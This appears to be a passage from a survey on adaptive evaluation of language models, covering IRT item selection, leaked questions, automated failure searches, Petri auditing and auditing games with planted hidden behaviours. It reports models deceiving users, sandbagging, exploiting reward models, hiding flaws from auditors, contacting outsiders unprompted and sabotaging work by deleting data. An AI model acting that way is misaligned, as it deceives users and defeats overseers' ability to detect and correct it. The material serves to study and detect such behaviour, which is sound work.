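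When the estimates are converted back into percentages of correct answers, ATLAS and the random sample are almost equally accurate. The average error was 2.0 percentage points for ATLAS and 2.4 for the random sample on HellaSwag, and 4.8 and 4.9 on WinoGrande. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the random sample did slightly better. So for estimating the overall percentage, ATLAS gives about the same answer as 100 random items with 30% to 60% fewer questions. That is a useful reduction, but much smaller than the 90% that Li and colleagues emphasize, which compares ATLAS with the whole benchmark.

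In the medical study, too, adapting contributed less than the headline result suggests. Zheng and colleagues gave 38 language models a bank of 2,815 examination questions, and separately gave each an adaptive test that stopped at a standard error of about 0.3. The adaptive tests averaged 37 questions and cut the average time from nearly seven hours to about eight minutes. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.988. But in simulations run beforehand, reaching a similar precision took 58 adaptively chosen questions or 89 random ones. Adapting thus shortened the test by about a third, and most of the saving came from leaving out some 2,700 questions that a random test would also have skipped. Adapting made only this much difference because most of the questions are almost equally hard (the standard deviation of their difficulties is only 0.20), so an adaptive rule has little to choose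 between.

Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive tests put all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. They attribute this to clear gaps between tiers of models, but such gaps can't easily explain it, because about a dozen neighbouring pairs differ by 0.01 or less on the full bank. With standard errors near 0.3, chance should have reversed about half of those pairs. The correlation is therefore safer to rely on than the identical ranking.

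*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* separates the effect of the ability scale from the effect of choosing items adaptively. It tested six language models, each at between 61 and 94 points in its training, on six benchmarks in three ways: with random items scored by percentage correct, with random items scored by ability, and with adaptively chosen items scored by ability. It then measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With 100 items, the average error in rank was 16.9 for percentages, 10.6 for abilities on random items, and 8.7 for the adaptive test, so most of the improvement came from the ability scale.

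Adapting the test did more to reduce noise. As a model trains, its measured score jumps up and down between checkpoints, which makes it hard to see whether training is working. On the study's measure of this noise, the three methods scored 19.8, 17.8 and 6.1. The adaptive test also avoided faulty questions. When an answer key is wrong, strong models tend to be marked wrong on the item and its discrimination is low, so the adaptive rule seldom picks it. On MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, a random sample of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01.

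Some tasks are scored on a scale instead of being marked right or wrong. A judge might give a summary or a translation 0.7 out of 1, for example. Balkır and colleagues extend the technique to such scores by using the Rasch curve for the expected score, μ. They treat the actual score as normally distributed around μ with variance *k*μ(1 − μ), where *k* measures how noisy the scoring is. The information in an item is then approximately μ(1 − μ)/*k*, so the most informative items are again those on which the target's expected score is near 0.5.

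They used this to rank models. Their program focuses on adjacent models whose order is still uncertain, and tends to test the cheaper of the two. They evaluated 21 models on five datasets with nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, each time holding out four models and calibrating on the other 17. Ranking the four took 87 items in total, about 2% of the full evaluation. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, was 0.75 against the full ranking, compared with 0.62 for random samples of equal cost.

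A fixed set of items, chosen because they had separated the calibration models well, achieved 0.71 and beat the adaptive test on four of the nine combinations. A well-chosen fixed set may therefore be nearly as good when the new models resemble the calibration models. The fixed set was much less dependable when Balkır and colleagues calibrated on three families of models and tested models from three others. The adaptive test then averaged 0.76 and the fixed set 0.63, and on both TruthfulQA measures the fixed set's ranking was closer to the reverse of the true order than to the true order itself. But that comparison ranked only three models, so swapping a single pair changes τ by two-thirds.

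The low figures for item use also exclude the work of calibration. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the savings outweigh this work after roughly 70 model evaluations on a dataset. A laboratory that tests every checkpoint of a training run will reach that number quickly, but someone comparing five models once would do better with a random sample of items.

### Targets beyond the end of the scale

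An evaluator can only match items to a target if the bank contains items at the target's level. The hardest question in the medical bank has a difficulty of 1.44, but the best models had abilities above 2. OpenAI's o1 took 73 questions to reach the required precision, compared with 23 for models with abilities near the middle of the bank's range, because the evaluator ran out of hard questions and had to ask many easier ones. o1 answered 90% of its questions correctly, whereas about 50% would be expected on a well-matched test.

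Benchmarks with hard items can have a similar problem. If no calibration model solved an item, the results do not show how hard it is. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* points out that all such items effectively receive the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than every calibration model will soon be given only these items, and the scale does not separate the easier ones from the harder ones. The paper recommends recalibrating regularly with newer models.

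Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, the method in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, writes new items instead. A reference group of nine open models attempts each item 40 times. The method has separate scales for refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following constrained instructions, and standing by a correct answer when the user pushes back. If a new target falls outside the range of the nine, a search program combines requests with ways of making them harder until it finds items that the target passes about half the time. The reference models then attempt the new items, and their results place those items on the existing scale.

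The method's developers tested it on five models from families outside the reference group of nine models. In seven of the 20 combinations of model and category, the model fell outside the reference group's range. For models inside the range, the quick adaptive estimate differed from the estimate based on all the calibrated items by an average of 0.13 to 0.24, depending on the category. For models outside the range, the average difference was between about 0.4 and 0.7 in three of the four categories.

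On harmful requests, for example, the strongest reference model had an ability of 1.05. Falcon-H1R-7B, one of the five new models, scored 4.91 on the adaptive test and 3.60 on the full set. Adding 47 new items to the full set lowered its estimate to 3.28. The extension corrected a large overestimate, but the difficulties of the new items are estimated from only a few successes. Under the Rasch model, the strongest reference model should pass an item of difficulty 3.28 in only about four of 40 attempts (10%), and the weaker ones should pass less often.

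The stated standard errors don't include this uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the new difficulties were exact. Phi-4-reasoning-plus's estimated ability to stand by a correct answer was 2.96 when the new items were combined with the full original set, but 2.35 when they were combined with only the items from its adaptive test. The standard errors were 0.02 and 0.04, far too small to account for the difference.

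### When the assumptions fail

A standard error in item response theory reflects only chance variation in the answers and assumes that the model and the item difficulties are correct. ATLAS shows how much this assumption can matter. Li and colleagues set a standard error threshold of 0.1, at which estimates should be off by about 0.08 on average. The average error was consistent with this on TruthfulQA, at 0.064, but was about twice the expected size on HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

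A single ability score makes sense only if a model that is better at one part of the item bank tends to be better at the rest. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 in algebra and 0 in geometry, and all the items have difficulty 1. A test with equal numbers of algebra and geometry items gives an ability estimate of 1.0. If the selection rule happens to choose 80% algebra, the estimate is 1.57, and if it chooses 80% geometry, the estimate is 0.43. The standard error is equally small each time. Two models with the same abilities may therefore appear to differ if they are tested on different mixtures.

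Evaluators can reduce the danger by fixing the share of items from each topic, as Li and colleagues recommend. Another option is to fit several abilities at once, but Fluid Benchmarking reports worse results with this than with one ability per benchmark. Fitting a single ability across all six benchmarks also gave worse results than fitting one for each. Zheng and colleagues found one dominant factor in their medical questions, but they checked this on students' answers. Language models' strengths and weaknesses could vary within the subject in ways that students' would not.

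**Independent answers.** The formula for the standard error adds up the information from each item, which is valid only if, for a target of given ability, success on one item doesn't make success on another more likely. For example, the formula gives a standard error of 0.32 for 40 matched items. But if those items consist of four questions on each of ten passages, and a target that understands a passage gets all four right, they provide only ten separate pieces of evidence, and the true standard error is 0.63. The estimate need not be biased, but the evaluator will stop too early and trust the result too much.

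Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, sent each question to the model separately, so that it had no memory of earlier ones. This removes one source of dependence between answers, and any evaluator can do it easily. Answers to questions that require the same fact are still dependent, because the model either learned that fact in training or did not.

Adaptive tests that use calibrated items assume that item difficulties carry over to new models. If every item is half a unit easier for a new family of models than it was for the calibration group, every ability estimate for that family will be half a unit too high. More testing won't reveal the error, because it only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Comparisons between models suffer more when the shift varies from item to item, because each model's error then depends on which items it received.

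Li and colleagues tested this on ARC, a set of school science questions. When they left all 321 models from the Mixtral family out of calibration and then tested them, the average error in the reconstructed percentage rose from about 3 points to 4.5. It rose by a similar amount when they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, and at the strictest precision setting the error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126. These increases in error are tolerable, but the later models came from the same public leaderboard as the earlier ones, so the result is weak evidence of how well calibration would carry over to a much stronger generation. Ling and colleagues report that after large gains in performance, the advantage of methods built on historical results may shrink until random sampling is competitive.

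Dynamic Boundary Evaluation removed each of its nine reference models in turn and recalibrated. The order of the items hardly changed, but their difficulties moved 2.5 to 3.6 times as far as chance would explain under the Rasch model. The relative difficulty of the items therefore depends on which AI model is tested. This had little practical effect among the nine, since no model's ability estimate moved by more than 0.082.

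When the calibration sample is small, some items appear highly discriminating only by luck. Adaptive selection favours items with high estimated discrimination, so it will pick too many of these, and the test's standard error will be too small. The main protection is a larger and more varied calibration group.

### Leaked questions

The final assumption is that the target hasn't seen the answers. Early experience with human test-takers showed that adaptive tests are vulnerable to leaks. A program that always chooses the most informative item uses a few excellent items in test after test and leaves much of the bank unused. Testers call the share of test-takers who see an item its *exposure*. In 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to take the new computerized version of the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. They memorized enough questions to show that candidates could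 pass them on, and the organization that ran the test scaled it back.

Leaked items can distort an adaptive test more than a random one. Suppose a target of ability 0 has memorized 5% of an item bank. On a random selection of items of difficulty 0, it scores 52.5% instead of 50%, and its estimated ability is 0.10. But if the memorized items are the ones an adaptive test selects most often, they might make up a quarter of that test. The test settles at the difficulty where the target gets half the items right. A target that already knows a quarter of the answers reaches that score by getting only a third of the remaining items right, which happens at a difficulty of 0.69. If it has memorized half of the items it is asked, its score stays above 50% at every difficulty, and the estimate rises towards the difficulty of the hardest items in the bank.

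One remedy from human testing is to choose at random among the few best items instead of always taking the best. ATLAS picks from the top five. On every benchmark, each item went to at most 12% of the models, and any two models' tests overlapped by 11% to 23% on average. Testers can also cap each item's exposure, enlarge the bank, and retire items after a while. All of these methods lose some precision per question. Fluid Benchmarking gives every model the same first item, so it has no such protection at the start.

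Leaked questions are harder to contain with language models than with human candidates, because a student can tell only some friends about a question, while training a model on it affects every copy of that model. Public benchmark questions are already online, so randomizing their order does not help if a model has been trained on them. Balkır and colleagues also note that developers could train specifically on the items an adaptive test is likely to choose.

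Zheng and colleagues used a secret question bank for this reason. Secrecy protects against accidental training on published questions, but when a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer could in principle keep the questions sent to it. A short adaptive test discloses fewer questions, 37 per model instead of 2,815. This advantage lasts only if successive models receive different questions, because reusing the bank's best questions would gradually disclose them.

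## Searching for failures with an evaluator that learns from the answers

A calibrated item bank contains only questions that somebody has already written, so it can't reveal a weakness that none of them touches. To find such a weakness, the evaluator has to write new tests, and usually does so in a loop:

1. The evaluator gives the target some existing questions, the *seed tests*, and records which ones it fails.
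2. It looks for something the failures have in common and forms a hypothesis, for example that the target misreads contract clauses with several exceptions.
3. It writes a new test that the target should fail if the hypothesis is right.
4. The judge decides whether the target failed. Someone also has to check that the test was fair, since no target can pass a question that has no right answer.
5. The evaluator revises the hypothesis. After a pass it may drop or narrow it, and after a failure it may try variations to see where the failures stop. Then it goes back to step 3.

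AdaTest, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg introduced in 2022, divided this work between a person and a language model. The model suggested tests similar to those the target had failed. The person threw out the invalid ones and sorted the rest into topics, which guided the next suggestions. Later systems leave nearly every step to language models.

### Learning from the target's mistakes

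Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, automated the loop and tried it in six areas: legal reasoning, forecasting, common misconceptions, politeness across cultures, harmful requests and cyberbullying. The target first answers an existing set of questions and writes out its reasoning. The evaluator, another language model, receives a sample of the questions with the target's reasoning and whether each answer was right. It writes a short profile of the target's weaknesses and a new question to test that profile. On legal questions, it found that GPT-4o-mini had trouble with, among other things, long clauses with several exceptions and clauses that look alike but differ in wording.

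Most of the proposed questions are discarded. A strong model checks whether each one is correct, on topic and difficult, and it rejected between 40% and 70% of them, depending on the area. A diversity rule then discards any question whose *embedding*, a list of numbers representing its meaning, is too close to that of an original question or a new one already accepted. This removed another 20% to 50%. If that is a share of the questions that passed the first check, between 15% and 48% of the proposed questions remained. Without the diversity rule, an evaluator that had found one hard question could ask it 40 times in slightly different words and report 40 failures.

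Brown and colleagues used questions about merger agreements to measure how much seeing the target's mistakes helps an evaluator write harder questions. GPT-4o was the evaluator, and the targets were Llama 3.1 405B and another copy of GPT-4o. The new questions were significantly harder when the evaluator knew which of the sample questions the target had got wrong, and they became harder still as the sample grew to between 16 and 32 questions. Seeing the target's reasoning helped further, but it made no difference for questions about common misconceptions. Even the evaluators that saw no earlier answers learned whether the target had failed each new question, so the comparison shows only the benefit of the extra information, not of feedback as a whole.

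The forecasting tests check whether the target's probabilities are consistent with each other, so nobody has to wait for the events. A model that gives one event a 50% chance, and a second event a 40% chance if the first happens, should give both happening a 20% chance. With Llama 3.1 70B as the evaluator, targets were about twice as inconsistent on the new questions as on the original ones. Part of this increase may be because Brown and colleagues gave the evaluator the ten least consistent examples to work from.

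The choice of evaluator made a similar difference. GPT-4o's inconsistency score rose from 0.33 to 0.62 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions instead of Llama 3.1 70B. A score from a search like this therefore depends on both the evaluator and the target, so two targets' scores are comparable only if equally capable evaluators tested them.

To check that the questions were valid, Brown and colleagues asked 20 people to label 20 questions about misconceptions. The majority agreed with the checking model on all 20, while individual labellers agreed with one another 71% of the time on average. This is a small check, since a model that is wrong about one question in seven would still get all 20 right about 5% of the time. It also covers only one of the six areas, and checking a question about a merger agreement might take a lawyer. One printed question, about the shape of a falling raindrop, labels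 two of its four options "C". One of those two says that raindrops have different shapes, which is arguably true, since small drops are round and large ones flatten.

Questions written for one target often work on others. Weaker models generally failed the same questions as strong models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so evaluators can reuse those questions as a fixed test. But a question that nearly every model fails is probably just hard, and reveals little about weaknesses specific to the target. The exception among strong models was o1-mini in forecasting, where the questions written for it were easier than those written for much weaker models. Brown and colleagues suspect that o1-mini is a poor forecaster and that easy questions were therefore enough to make it fail.

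### Pressing on or looking elsewhere

An evaluator that has found a weakness can write more questions like the ones that exposed it, or it can try a new subject. Writing similar questions shows how far the weakness extends but may use up the whole budget. An evaluator that keeps changing the subject will find isolated failures without showing how far any of them extends.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, use an explicit rule for this choice. Their system has a broad search and a local search. For the broad search, it groups the questions asked so far by meaning, shows a language model one example from each group, and asks for a question on a different topic. For the local search, it changes a name or a detail in an earlier question and keeps the topic. The questions form a tree, in which each new question branches off the one that prompted it. The system extends the branch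 with the highest score:

score = *f* + β√(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *f* is the share of the branch's tests that the target failed, *n* is the number of tests in the branch, and *N* is the number in all the branches under comparison. The first term favours branches that have produced failures, and the second favours branches with few tests. The constant β sets the weight on exploration. The evaluator uses the same rule to choose between the broad and the local search.

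Suppose branch A has 8 failures in 20 tests, branch B has 1 failure in 4, and β is 0.5. A scores 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 and B scores 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70, so the search tests B next despite its lower failure rate. If the target passes the next two tests on B, B's score falls to 0.54 and the search returns to A.

With β at 0.1, the search would have stayed in A from the start. With β at zero, it would follow the observed failure rate alone, and as long as some branch contained a failure, it would never return to a branch whose first test passed. In the earlier example with 20 kinds of task, the target passes a single test in the weak category 60% of the time, so a search with β at zero could miss the weakness permanently after one pass.

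Language models that search without a formula can get stuck too. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an investigating agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. The remedy was to run many agents separately and pool their findings, since they are unlikely to all fixate on the same wrong idea.

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, using five existing benchmarks as seeds. The models failed between 31% and 90% of the new questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. The broad search used between 27% and 82% of the budget, and its share had no consistent relationship with the failure rate. Against Llama 3.1 8B, 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions produced failures. The rate was 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, an earlier automated search for weaknesses, and 35% to 46% for PAIR, which keeps rewriting a prompt until the target fails. PAIR's final success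 rate was much higher, at 90% to 99%, because it gets many attempts at each prompt.

A high failure rate could also come from asking about one weakness again and again. Huang and colleagues therefore group the failures using both the question and a description of what went wrong, because the target can fail questions on the same topic for different reasons. To describe a group, a language model compares typical failures with borderline ones, and each borderline failure with the most similar question that the target got right. The search found 10 to 19 groups in each of four models, whereas the models' failures on the existing benchmarks formed 2 to 6. For Llama 3.1 8B, 37% of the failures found by ProbeLLM belonged to no group, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR. Some groups will be accidents of the search, so a group is only a candidate failure mode until the evaluator has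 tested new inputs of the same kind.

### Petri

To find out whether a model would deceive its user or disable a monitoring system, the evaluator has to create a situation and see what the model does, because questions with a checkable answer can't show this. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the technical report on the toolbox introduced earlier, explains how a language model can improvise such situations.

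A researcher begins with a *seed instruction*, a paragraph describing a scenario and what to look for. In one example, the auditor poses as a partner in a wealth-management firm and asks the target for investment advice. The client files show that an update tomorrow will make the target recommend riskier investments, because these bring in higher fees. The auditor writes the target's background instructions, invents the files and the tools for reading them, and plays the client firm. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up a plausible result and sends it back, so nothing happens outside the conversation.

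If a line of questioning fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another. The abandoned branch is no longer in the target's context, so an earlier refusal doesn't make the target respond more cautiously. Rollback makes the search more powerful, but a transcript of only the final branch doesn't show how many attempts came before it, so Petri's transcript viewer displays the branches side by side.

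Afterwards, the judge extracts important passages from the transcript, writes a summary based on them, and scores the conversation on 36 dimensions such as deception of the user and self-preservation. Anthropic found that a judge invents fewer details when it has to quote the evidence first.

The early auditors were poor at adapting. After a refusal they kept asking in much the same way or applied more pressure, which usually led to further refusals. Anthropic had to rewrite their instructions to encourage earlier rollbacks. Some auditors gave up after one setback. Others pushed the target into behaviour that matters only if it arises without pressure. In tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, some auditors asked whether any authorities ought to know, so a target that then contacted the authorities was following a hint.

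For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seed instructions. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each served as both auditor and judge, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores per target. On overall misaligned behaviour, scored from 0 to 1, Anthropic reports about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.42 to 0.44 for a group that included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users most often.

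The ranking calls for some caution. Anthropic made one of the two best-scoring models, and had tuned the judge's instructions for another of its own models. Using several judges helps, but GPT-5 rated three of OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. The scores also have no absolute meaning, because each one averages over seed instructions, most of which are meant to provoke a behaviour other than the one being scored.

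In Petri, both the auditor and people adapt the tests. Anthropic's researchers read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, placed in a fictional company, reported wrongdoing to outsiders. They formed four hypotheses about what prompted this and tested each on several models, changing one feature of the scenario at a time. Three held up generally: models reported more often when they had more autonomy, when the company's leaders were complicit, and when there was actual wrongdoing. The fourth was that models react to ominous hints, such as a remark that a regulator must not find out, but these hints measurably affected only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. Some models also reported harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

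The auditor explores freely within a scenario, but it depends on people to supply the scenario. Anthropic found that models were good at varying a seed instruction but poor at inventing realistic new ones, so the seed library limits what a default run can find. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests look more realistic. Meridian Labs develops the current version with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, this version has more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, and audits last up to 30 turns by default.

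### How often do auditors find a planted flaw?

Nothing so far shows how many failures these searches miss. Researchers can estimate this by planting flaws, like the chemistry weakness in the study by Zhou and colleagues. When the flaw is a hidden behaviour, they call the exercise an *auditing game*. One team trains a model to have the behaviour, and auditors investigate the model without knowing what the behaviour is.

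In the game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025, the model secretly pursued high scores from the system used to train it, even when those scores didn't reflect good answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found this hidden objective. It also cites a game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

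People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave Marks's game to AI agents. A single agent with tools for chatting, searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal workings solved it 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. If agents succeed independently, a group of ten would include at least one success 75% of the time, so finding the answer is easier than recognizing it among the wrong ones. These figures may overstate how well the agents work, since Anthropic developed them on the same game. Another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, produced transcripts that revealed 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but they were mixed with many others for a person to review.

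AuditBench is larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on sample conversations that display it or on documents that describe it. They used two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes 56 models in all. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

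| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri's default scenarios | 30.9% |
| Many generated passages for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts for which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the target's answer has to continue | 51.6% |
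| A change to the target's internal workings meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

A tool's value depends on how the agent uses it. The three most successful tools all used another model to produce many varied inputs. When the agent had to write those inputs itself, it succeeded no more often than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a plain-text continuation tool, the agent never tried it.

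Some tools misdirected the search. Models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. With Petri's transcripts, the agent questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of these runs its questions were about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. The transcripts helped with some behaviours but not others. The agent recognized a target's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but recognized strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

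Even with good evidence, the agent didn't always form the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour made the model increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. By the formula given earlier, a pass from a search with 22% power would lower a 50% chance of a flaw only to 44%. A real audit might do worse, because nobody could say which of ten guesses was right. Since every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, these success rates don't measure how often the agent would report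 a flaw in a sound model.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include benign models. They trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results of about 2,100 Petri conversations with each model. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the others.

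Petri's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its judge had flagged almost all the incriminating conversations with the other two, but averaging the scores obscured this evidence. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts scored 10 out of 10 and the rest scored 3, the average would be less than 0.07 higher than if they had all scored 3. Bowman succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, which makes sense when the question is whether a model ever does something, not how often.

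This was a single game with five models, and coin tosses would get all five right 3% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues had also not trained the saboteurs to hide, and the reasoning of some included a stated intention to sabotage. The result shows that Anthropic's audit can catch a model that makes no effort to escape it, which is all that Treutlein and colleagues claim.

### Would the same auditors find natural flaws?

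Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internals, whereas a flaw that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Someone also described each planted flaw in a sentence before creating it, so a short guess can match it. A natural flaw may have no short description.

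In other ways, planted flaws are harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, whereas many natural flaws are easy to see. The agent reliably identified flattery from ordinary conversation, even in models that would not admit to it. An auditor may also report a genuine problem that Llama had before the flaw was planted, which would count as a wrong guess. An agent's detection rate on AuditBench is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on its rate for natural flaws.

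AuditBench gives some reason to doubt that planted flaws show which search method is best, because the ranking of tools changed even from one set of planted flaws to another. Plain-text continuation with generated passages succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than it. A developer who had tried the tools only on document-trained models would have trusted the winner far too much. It is safer to test a search method on flaws planted in several ways and report the detection rate for each, since an average depends on the mixture of flaws the researchers chose.

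Automated auditors can find natural behaviours. Anthropic credits its agent with finding several in Claude 4 models, including a tendency to drift into what the company calls "spiritual bliss". But nobody knows how many others the agent missed, so these discoveries can't be used to calculate a detection rate. Evaluators could get closer to a detection rate by running a new search on an older model whose faults were discovered only after release, using an auditor that has not been exposed to reports of them. Even this would leave out faults that no user has noticed, which may be the hardest to find.

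## Estimating how often failures occur

After a search finds failures, a developer will want to know how often users will run into them. The share of the search's tests that failed doesn't estimate this, though it is the easiest figure to quote.

In the earlier example with 20 kinds of task, the target fails 40% of the time in one category, which makes up 5% of its use, and 2% of the time in the others, so its overall failure rate in use is 3.9%. If an evaluator puts a tenth of the tests in the weak category, the target will fail about 6% of all the tests. It will fail about 21% if half the tests are there, and about 36% if nine-tenths are. These differences come entirely from how the evaluator distributes the tests. The failure rates that Huang and colleagues obtained with ProbeLLM also depend on which tests were chosen, so they measure how well the search worked against each model, not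 how often a user would get a wrong answer.

The raw failure rate can rise even when the target has improved. If the developer halves the failure rate in the weak category, but the next evaluator is skilled enough to run 90% of the tests there instead of 10%, the raw rate rises from 6% to 18%.

### The failure that drew attention

Even a failure rate for the weak category alone is too high if, as in the earlier example, it includes the failure that first drew the evaluator's attention to the category. If that first test had passed, the evaluator would have moved on and reported no rate for the category, so any reported rate that includes the first test starts with a failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the evaluator runs *k* further tests, the rate that includes the first failure averages (1 + *kp*)/(*k* + 1).

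| True failure rate | Average reported rate with 4 further tests | Average reported rate with 20 further tests |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 43% |
| 10% | 28% | 14% |
| 2% | 22% | 7% |

The error is largest when failures are rare and the follow-up is short. After four further tests, a category with a true rate of 2% appears to fail more than ten times as often as it really does. The further tests alone give the right rate on average if the evaluator picked them at random within the category and fixed their number beforehand.

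Choosing which category to report causes a similar error. If a target fails 10% of the time in each of 20 categories, and the evaluator runs 20 tests in each, the category that looks worst will show a failure rate of about 24% on average. No single test causes this error, so the evaluator can't correct it by leaving one out and needs to run fresh tests in the chosen category.

### Weighting the tests

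To estimate the rate in use from a lopsided set of tests, the evaluator can count each failure as more or less than one. The method is called *importance weighting*, and the weight of a test is

*w* = *p* / *q*

where *p* is the share of real use that the case makes up, and *q* is the chance that the evaluator selects it. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the number of tests. If the evaluator picks at random within each category, *p* and *q* can refer to whole categories.

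Suppose the evaluator of the target described above runs 100 tests, 50 of them from the weak category. Twenty of those 50 fail, and so does one of the other 50.

| | Share of use | Share of tests | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak category | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Everything else | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 21 | 3.9 |

The raw failure rate is 21%, and the weighted rate is 3.9%, which is correct. The weights work because a case that makes up a share *p* of use is drawn with probability *q* and counts *p*/*q* when drawn, so on average it contributes *p*, whatever *q* is. This holds even if the evaluator changes the probabilities after every test based on the results, as long as each weight uses the probability at the time of the draw. An adaptive evaluation can therefore give an *unbiased* failure rate, one that is right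 on average over many repetitions.

A single run can still be far off. With this split, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, almost the same as for 100 tests drawn at random from real use. The extra tests in the weak category barely improve precision because about half of all failures in real use come from the other categories, which received only 50 tests. The most precise split puts 16 tests in the weak category and has a standard error of 1.6 points. Random sampling would need about 150 tests to match it. An evaluator who wants to estimate the overall rate should therefore put far fewer tests in the weak category than one who wants to study its failures.

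If the evaluator puts 95 of the 100 tests in the weak category, the weight of each of the other five rises to 19. About 90% of the time, none of those five fails and the estimate is near 2%. Otherwise, a single failure adds 19 percentage points, which brings the estimate to about 21%. The estimates still average 3.9%, but a single run is unlikely to give a figure close to that.

### When the evaluator improvises

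The weights work only if every case on which the target might fail had a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the evaluator had tested only the weak category, the formula would give about 2%, and the evaluator could not tell from the results that the other 1.9 points were missing.

A rule that always tests the most suspicious case breaks this condition, because it gives every other case no chance of being selected. The evaluator can still use suspicions, but must turn them into selection probabilities and select cases at random according to them. Drawing a fixed share of the tests at random from ordinary use helps. If that share is 10%, every case is selected at no less than a tenth of its natural rate, so no weight can exceed 10.

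An evaluator who improvises tests does not know the selection probabilities that the formula requires. A human tester may be able to explain why test 37 was about leap years, but not how probable that choice was. If the evaluator is a language model, a program can calculate the probability of the text the model wrote. But this is not the probability of selecting the test if the evaluator then discards many of the drafts, as Brown and colleagues did. The share of real users who send such a request is also unknown.

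Sorting the tests into categories afterwards and weighting each category by its share of use corrects the mix of categories, but it assumes that the tests within each one resemble ordinary use. Suppose the improviser chose awkward requests in the categories where the target rarely fails, and the target fails on 10% of these instead of 2%. The weighted estimate is then 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5%, nearly three times the true rate.

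### Active testing

*Active Testing* (2021), by Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, applies importance weighting when the evaluator has a large pool of inputs but has the resources to find the right answer for only a few. A second model, the *surrogate*, predicts the tested model's error on each input, and the evaluator draws inputs with probability proportional to that predicted error. The surrogate can learn from each checked answer, which changes the probabilities for the next draw.

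The weights need an adjustment because the evaluator never draws the same input twice. For test number *m*, out of *M* tests from a pool of *N* inputs, the weight is

*v* = 1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1]

Before the *m*th draw, *N* − *m* + 1 inputs are left. If they all have the same chance of selection, *q*, then *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and the weight is 1. Suppose the evaluator makes 100 tests from a pool of 1,000. The first input drawn gets a weight of 0.19 if its chance of selection was ten times the average, and 9.1 if it was a tenth of the average.

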